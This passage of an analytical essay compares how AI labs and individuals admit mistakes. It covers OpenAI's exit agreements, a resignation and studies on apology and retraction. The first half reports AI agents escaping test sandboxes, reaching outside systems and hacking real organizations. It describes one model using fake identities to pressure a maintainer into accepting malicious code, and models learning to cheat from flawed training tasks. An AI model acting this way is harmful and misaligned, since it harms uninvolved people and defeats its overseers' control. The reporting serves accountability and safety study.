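OpenAI blamed both the model's persistence and evaluations designed for shorter tasks. It did not call any decision wrong, and presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, because limited, monitored use had revealed the problems early. This argument is partly fair, but OpenAI had built the model to persist, so whoever approved its use arguably should have checked first whether the sandbox would contain it. OpenAI does not discuss this.

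The post also has few numbers. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehavior in a "small set" of replayed cases, but it gave no figures. It also did not say when it paused access or how many failures came before the pause. In a footnote, it disclosed that outsiders had seen the published results before it took them down, and that six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited them. These consequences seem harmless, but they are the only ones in the post that reached people outside OpenAI, and many readers will have missed the footnote.

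### The September pause

OpenAI disclosed that models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during a test, and that several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that July incident, OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. Then, on September 20, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet.

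OpenAI's monitoring detected the access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), identified the cause as a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the system that turns website names into network addresses. It also noted that OpenAI had disclosed the incident before November, so the new post mainly added an explanation and a list of safeguards.

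OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually attack its isolation barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI also conceded that even several layers of isolation could not guarantee that a more capable model would stay inside.

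That statement is candid about the limits of the technology, but in these two news accounts OpenAI blames a wrong setting and the difficulty of containment, and neither account mentions a decision the company regrets. A reader might want to know why one wrong setting was enough to connect a model to the internet two months after OpenAI began rebuilding its defenses.

### The British test, described twice

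In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Some of them instead acted on the real internet, against people and organizations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

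| Model | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, a week after staff discovered the activity, describes the institute's own role in detail. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agents to conclude wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI added that this error did not fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way even with correct instructions.

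AISI also blamed its own judgment. When models were weaker, it had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This comes closer to faulting management than anything in OpenAI's July post. Elsewhere AISI described the test more favorably, as a "controlled evaluation", although agents had been acting against strangers for up to three days before a general security alert went off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

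Outside experts mostly agreed about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had begun in different ways, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed access on purpose.

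Anthropic's explanations became fuller over about three months. In July, it disclosed that three of its models had compromised three organizations' systems during tests run with an outside partner. It found those incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and attributed them to a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). When AISI published its report a few days later, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In both statements, Anthropic drew attention to the test conditions.

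At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the July incidents on "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the company's models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, which happened in a partner's environment, but conceded that a company-wide security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

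The post describes something close to a bad decision, though Anthropic does not call it one. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on simulated tasks, and it may learn to cheat if a flawed task rewards cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Even afterward, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and flawed tasks stayed in use. Anthropic suspects this contributed to the incidents.

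To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment makes the explanation plausible but can't show what caused the real incidents. Someone at Anthropic presumably chose how fast to produce new tasks, and the post does not say whether that choice was a mistake.

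In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) focused on the model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, which makes the model look worse than AISI's overall figure of 10 runs in 122. Anthropic judged the conduct severely dishonest. It also said that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, but acknowledged that this was AISI's standard practice at the time.

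Anthropic replayed parts of the attack to see whether its model would stop. From the middle or later stages, the model stopped without prompting in only 2 percent of attempts, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). When researchers added evidence that the targeted developers were real people, it stopped in 5 percent. These results, which Anthropic itself published, make it hard to blame the incident entirely on the test's design.

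On the same day, AISI (2026) published its own analysis of the model's behavior. It repeated that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves. Each body therefore accepted responsibility for what it controlled. Newer Claude models did much less of this, and Anthropic suggested that better training might be part of the reason. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI could not rule out that the models had recognized a test. Anthropic's explanation is more convenient for a company selling the newer models, and the evidence does not yet show which explanation is right.

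Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by AISI, a leading British safety institute. AISI's candor in its report may have contributed to this decision, but the connection is unclear.

### What companies must now report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. Fines under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

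These duties are narrow. Under SB 53, an incident is critical mainly if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AISI's incident would probably not qualify. The sycophantic update would not have either, unless somebody could show that it had contributed to a death or a catastrophe in one of the ways the law lists. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their incidents therefore seems to go beyond what California requires.

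The reports also go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. A company can comply without publishing anything about an incident. The public is due to get only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its document for complying with both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which also requires developers to report serious incidents. It says that OpenAI's process for assessing the gravest risks covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. The incidents of July and September involved internal research models, so it matters how OpenAI interprets "in some cases".

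### The investigations that followed

Regulators can ask for much more than these reports contain. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began an inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

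The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The disclosures may have hurt them legally, but they could hardly have kept the incidents secret for long, because the organizations whose systems were hacked might have disclosed them. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If so, a company has a reason to describe an incident as research.

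### Fuller or more guarded

First reports will probably lack detail because of the deadlines. AISI needed a week for its first account and about 12 weeks for its analysis of the model. Anthropic missed an incident in its review of 141,000 runs and disclosed it in September. A report written within 72 hours would have omitted far more. It could still be useful, because officials could compare a dated early account with the polished version.

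Anthropic published its October assessment despite the investigation, about a week after the FTC confirmed the subpoenas and less than a month before it sold shares to the public. But it had promised the analysis in August, and AISI was publishing its own, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had published nothing.

The companies seem more guarded about their decisions. OpenAI called a launch "the wrong call" in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before either of these investigations. OpenAI in its July 2026 post and Anthropic in its August post describe faults in models and safeguards at length, but neither says that management chose badly. AISI, which neither investigation targets, did admit that summer that it had been slow to reach a judgment. We would expect this pattern if lawyers were reading the drafts, because evidence that managers overruled a warning is more useful to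 an investigator asking whether a company misled its customers than evidence that a model misbehaved in a test.

The pattern is based on very few reports, though, and there is another explanation. The 2025 decision was simple and millions of people could see its consequences, whereas the causes of the 2026 incidents were harder to trace to one choice. Settling the question would require comparing a company's confidential report to a regulator with its public account of the same incident, and no such pair is available.

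An outside investigator with access to the company's files could partly fill the gap. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

The terms of publication matter as much as access. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that autumn, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses this at the top and says that Anthropic made no redactions. Under terms announced the same month for METR staff working inside the company, Anthropic gave up the veto but can still require narrow redactions.

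## How organizations and individuals differ in candor and in cost

Outsiders can compare an organization's account of a mistake with that of someone who worked there, though they cannot yet compare a company's confidential incident report with its public one. The individual usually judges the mistake more harshly, while an organization that makes an effort gives more of the facts and a better remedy. Neither individuals nor organizations seem to have lost much by admitting mistakes.

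### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quoted on May 17. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many employees, these shares were worth millions of dollars.

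Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, said publicly that he had signed only to keep his equity (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman apologized on X the day after Vox's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in its documents. "This is on me," he wrote, adding that he was "genuinely embarrassed." He said he had not known about the provision but should have.

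Few statements by OpenAI itself accept blame so directly. But Altman's claim that he had not known about the clauses soon looked doubtful. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of exit documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the documents that let OpenAI take back equity. In April 2023, Altman had also signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds the staff's shares. Chief executives sign many papers without studying them, so he may have been telling the truth. OpenAI did not explain how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge.

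OpenAI's threat to take back equity worked as long as people believed it, and most of them signed, so Altman's assurance that the company had never taken any back was also less comforting than it sounded. OpenAI gave some people seven days to decide and told one of them that refusing "could impact your equity". When another former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future share sales, which are usually the only way staff of a private company can turn their shares into money. OpenAI had held one in February 2024 that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman did not mention the deadlines or the threat about share sales.

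OpenAI's response came five days after Altman's and was more useful to the people affected. Altman had offered to help former employees who contacted him. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to former employees itself and told them it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

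OpenAI also said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. It did not say how many people had signed, who had designed the policy, or what it was for. Kwon told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. So OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks before Vox exposed it, and the public learned only through the leak how long the provision had been in place.

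Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered employees' questions about the agreements at a weekly meeting. All three had reportedly signed some of the documents. Staff could therefore question the people responsible, unlike readers of a public apology, but those people were also explaining their own conduct.

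OpenAI gave up some power over its critics, though Vox's report had already made that power hard to use. Altman kept his job. Kokotajlo probably lost less than he expected, because the company's message covered people who had not signed, but he could not have known that when he made his decision.

The agreements gave former OpenAI employees a strong financial reason, for up to five years, not to contradict the company. Their silence about its record before 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing critical to say.

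### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer contained the ban when David Robinson left in the autumn of 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On October 3 he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quoted him as writing that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

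Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. He argued that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In July, OpenAI had credited the same practice with revealing an internal model's misbehavior early. Both claims can be true, because a company can learn from failures as long as each one is small enough to recover from. Robinson doubted that they would stay that small.

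His claim about staffing was the easiest to check. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making airplanes fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. OpenAI could have answered by naming such a person, but its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Pusateri also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring.

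The part about slowing down was accurate. OpenAI had resumed training only two days before the essay appeared, and that same week it shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But Pusateri admitted no mistake, and none of the improvements he listed involved hiring the kind of specialist Robinson had found missing.

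Robinson mostly judged his employer rather than admitting a mistake of his own. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed a culture in which everyone was rushing from one launch to the next. He wrote of himself, "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought" for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues had been too busy to consider them. He had overseen the 12 reports in which OpenAI told the public how safe its new models were, so the most useful thing he could add is which ones he would now write differently.

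He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. We don't know what he lost by publishing the essay, but he probably did not have to choose between publishing it and keeping his shares, a choice Kokotajlo had expected to face.

### Ten pairs compared

| Matter | The person's account | The organization's account | What prompted them | Visible cost of admitting it |
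|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's false names, 2007 | Karnofsky gave his motive and some of the acts, but left others out | The board gave a severe judgment and a penalty, but described no particular act | Exposure by MetaFilter readers | Hard to separate from the penalties for the deception |
| CEA's bias toward longtermism | Dalton called it "somewhat underhand" | The mistakes page lists several projects but calls for clearer labeling | Readers' complaints | None |
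| MIRI's 2017 research programme | Soares wrote that it had "largely failed" and gave three possible causes | The newsletter reported "less concrete progress than we expected" | Volunteered | None in its funding |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Besiroglu admitted a mistake and cited the contract | Epoch AI gave the terms and conceded that it could have told contributors more | A forum post | Little beyond the harm from the secrecy |
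| 80,000 Hours' OpenAI listings | Barnes admitted posting a vague disclaimer | No entry on the mistakes page | Forum criticism | None |
| Caution over GPT-2 | Clark admitted a "poor record" of forecasting; Brundage defended the release | OpenAI called the caution "outsized" | Volunteered | None |
| OpenAI's openness | Sutskever and Altman each said the company had been wrong, in opposite directions | OpenAI described support for open models as "a consistent theme" | Questions from a reporter and a Reddit user | None apart from the effects of Musk's suit |
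| OpenAI's exit agreements | Altman accepted blame but gave no dates | OpenAI gave a remedy but no cause | Vox's report | Some power over former staff |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | An employee conceded that the old policy had seemed binding | Anthropic explained the new policy without discussing that impression | Volunteered | Little beyond the anger at the change |
| OpenAI's safety culture | Robinson called it broken | OpenAI listed improvements and admitted nothing | Robinson's resignation | Unknown for Robinson; none for OpenAI |

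In most of these pairs, the individual used stronger words than the organization, but blunt speakers do not always give more detail. Sutskever, for example, did not name any research that OpenAI should have withheld, and Epoch AI's dry, formal statement included more that embarrassed Epoch than Besiroglu's comment did.

The sample also exaggerates how much people and organizations disagree. Employees who think their organization's account is fair have little reason to write another, so we mostly see accounts from dissatisfied people. Several of these people were assessing other people's decisions. Karnofsky, Besiroglu, Barnes and, on the exit agreements, Altman were admitting to something they themselves had done or allowed. Their statements were not clearly more candid than those of organizations, and Karnofsky's contained false claims.

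### Lawyers and injured people

Legal risk is the most obvious reason for an organization to say less. GiveWell's board cited legal advice when it cut its recording. Legal caution may also explain why CEA's entry on FTX is guarded and why OpenAI never formally adopted Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history.

The best-known evidence that admitting a mistake can reduce legal trouble comes from medicine. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it concluded that poor care had injured them. It continued to defend care it considered reasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. Monthly new claims per 100,000 patient encounters fell about 36 percent, from 7.03 to 4.52, and lawsuits fell about 65 percent, from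 2.13 to 0.75. The health system also resolved claims faster and spent less on them.

The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the program may be only partly responsible for the results. The program also combined admissions of error with compensation, so it is hard to tell what an apology alone would have achieved. Still, the study is good evidence that a large institution can routinely admit errors without a surge in lawsuits.

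OpenAI's exit agreements are the closest parallel. The company knew who was affected, could write to each of them, and could give them back their freedom to speak. CEA was in a similar position with the applicants EA Grants had kept waiting, since it could still pay what it owed.

Most safety mistakes at AI companies differ from hospital errors. A hospital that admits an error usually deals with one injured patient, while an AI company's admission may reach regulators, investors and thousands of possible plaintiffs. OpenAI could not identify everyone whom its flattering version of ChatGPT had misled, and a company cannot settle a federal investigation by compensating a few users. The Michigan results therefore support disclosure to particular people much more than they support public confession.

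Legal risk also doesn't fully explain who stays silent. Anthropic went ahead with its unflattering analysis of Mythos 5 while the FTC was investigating it. 80,000 Hours faced no known investigation when it stopped updating its mistakes page. It may have decided the page was no longer worth the work.

### Donors and investors

Executives might also fear losing investors, but this fear may be misplaced, at least for ordinary bad news. *Mea Culpa* (2004), by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens, examines how 14 companies explained their results in annual reports over 21 years. Companies that took responsibility for poor performance had higher share prices a year later, according to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. In a separate experiment, people also thought better of a company that blamed itself.

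Lee's explanation is that managers who accept responsibility seem more in control, because if they caused the problem, they can presumably fix it. Few executives write this way, however. Tiedens told CFO that many find it hard to consider that they may have contributed to their company's poor performance.

The share-price study covered only fourteen companies and can't establish that the admissions caused the rise. Managers may have been more willing to admit problems they already knew how to fix, and share prices may have risen because of the fixes. Admitting to a disappointing year is also much less serious than admitting that an AI agent broke into someone else's computers.

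If Lee is right about control, investors should reward a company for naming a fault it can correct. Redwood's retrospective did this by listing decisions the team could make differently next time. MIRI's did not, because Soares could not say whether the research had been badly done or was impossible. But investors may reward a company for naming a fixable cause whether or not it is the main one. For example, a company that blames a wrong network setting may reassure shareholders without telling them whether managers had rushed the work.

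The nonprofits, including 80,000 Hours, MIRI and Epoch AI, have mostly kept their donors after publishing their mistakes. But they share a funder that has the staff and access to investigate for itself, and a charity that depends on donations from thousands of strangers might lose more of its donors.

80,000 Hours' reviews were more candid when it was raising money than when it was not, which suggests that donors can also make an organization more candid. Silence can cost money too. MIRI's donors were complaining that they knew too little about its research even before they heard that the research was failing.

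Donors who ask questions and can check the answers give a charity a reason to disclose weaknesses before somebody else finds them, but donors who only read the headline may give more to a rival that has published no mistakes.

### One author or many

Several people usually handle an organization's statements, and each can soften them. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what its researchers could appropriately publish, with a "chilling effect" on research about the dangers of AGI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Brundage also left partly because of limits on publishing, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Both men were critics of the company, but they described the same problem independently.

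Reviewers can remove errors as well as harsh words. Karnofsky, Besiroglu and Altman each published a statement quickly, and each said something that was wrong or soon looked doubtful. In all three cases, the organization took longer over its own statement, which improved on some part of the first.

Redwood was blunt and accurate in a retrospective that Ziegler wrote on behalf of his team. The UK AI Security Institute admitted poor judgment in a report issued in the institute's name. Organizations can therefore write candidly, but more people have the chance to make the text vague, and somebody in charge has to stop them.

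An individual can avoid this negotiation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a page called *Mistakes*. He uses it to list posts in which a central claim was wrong or overconfident, so that readers can judge how far to trust him. He excludes spelling errors, errors in his collections of links, and failed predictions.

This rule is narrower than GiveWell's and easier to apply. A reader can open the original post and see what Alexander claimed. Alexander needs no one's permission to add an entry, and he has no colleagues whom it might embarrass. He also has no board, funder or successor to insist on an entry he would rather leave out. GiveWell's page covers many people's work and has survived a change of chief executive, whereas Alexander's depends on one person's continued interest in his own errors.

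The pages also cover different kinds of harm. When Alexander is wrong, readers hold a false belief until he corrects it. GiveWell's errors can send millions of dollars to the wrong program, and CEA's errors left people waiting for money it had promised them. An individual writer risks less by being candid, partly because he has less harm to admit.

### New managers and old mistakes

New managers can admit their predecessors' mistakes without embarrassing themselves. On its mistakes page, CEA criticizes the 2016 conference emails much more harshly than the 2018 handbook. The people who sent the emails had left, while Dalton, who produced the handbook, had become CEA's head. The emails were worse conduct, which may explain some of the difference, but we would also expect this difference if it is easier to condemn people who no longer work there.

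Nicole Ross's detailed account of EA Grants is another example. She had access to the files but little responsibility for the failures, most of which happened before she joined.

Turnover makes mistakes easier to admit, but it also removes the people who could explain them. A new manager may not know what happened. CEA's staff, for example, learned about some of the organization's older problems from an outside auditor.

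Several of the most striking admissions came from people still at the organizations concerned. Soares was still running MIRI when he wrote that the research he cared about most had failed. GiveWell has an entry about the 2007 deception even though Hassenfeld, who took part in it, is now its chief executive. He has less to fear from the entry than he would have had in 2008, because GiveWell has since built a long record. The passage of time may make admissions easier, as a change of staff can.

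### Careers

An individual who admits an error seems to have more at stake than an organization, because one bad mistake can define a person's career. Research on scientists is somewhat reassuring. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones, 2013) examined citations to researchers' earlier papers after a journal retracted one of their articles. These citations fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year relative to those of closely matched papers by other people, but there was no such loss when the researchers had reported the error themselves.

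That is encouraging for anyone considering reporting their own mistakes, but the two groups of scientists may have differed in other ways. People who report their own errors usually made them honestly, while outsiders are more likely to expose fraud. Readers may therefore have been responding to the kind of error rather than to who reported it.

Comparing Redwood with Epoch AI raises the same difficulty. Redwood fared better after its correction than Epoch AI did, but it had only exaggerated a research result, whereas Epoch AI had kept a sponsor's identity from people who were working for it. Epoch AI might have suffered just as much even if it had disclosed the sponsor before others did.

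Most scientists who lose confidence in their own findings do not disclose it. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their findings, provided they were at fault and the reason was not just someone else's failure to replicate the study. Rohrer, Tierney, Uhlmann and colleagues (2021) published 13 such statements. In their survey of 316 researchers from various fields, 44 percent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but few had said so publicly.

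Survey respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, so the true share could be lower. Still, the gap between private doubt and public admission is wide even among people with no lawyers or communications staff to hold them back. That is a good reason not to assume that individuals are naturally more candid, especially since we notice those who speak and have no list of those who kept quiet.

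In the AI cases, the people who spoke most freely usually either ran their organization or had left it. Altman could call OpenAI's policy embarrassing with little risk of being fired. Soares and Yudkowsky led MIRI. Robinson, Brundage and Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI after resigning. Karnofsky lost his post in 2008 for the deception rather than for being candid about it, and he later led a much larger organization.

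Employees who want to stay have more to worry about. CNN (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Bot Mutiny's account of Robinson's departure noted that OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

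Neither case shows that OpenAI punishes people for candor, and a company must be able to dismiss staff who discriminate or leak secrets. But a colleague deciding whether to speak up can't easily tell which explanation is true, and may stay quiet to be safe.

Some current employees do make public admissions, usually in forum comments and about something fairly limited. A member of MIRI's communications staff, an Anthropic employee, and Barnes all did this, and their employers do not seem to have objected. All three also defended their organization's main decision in the same discussion, which probably made the admissions easier to tolerate.
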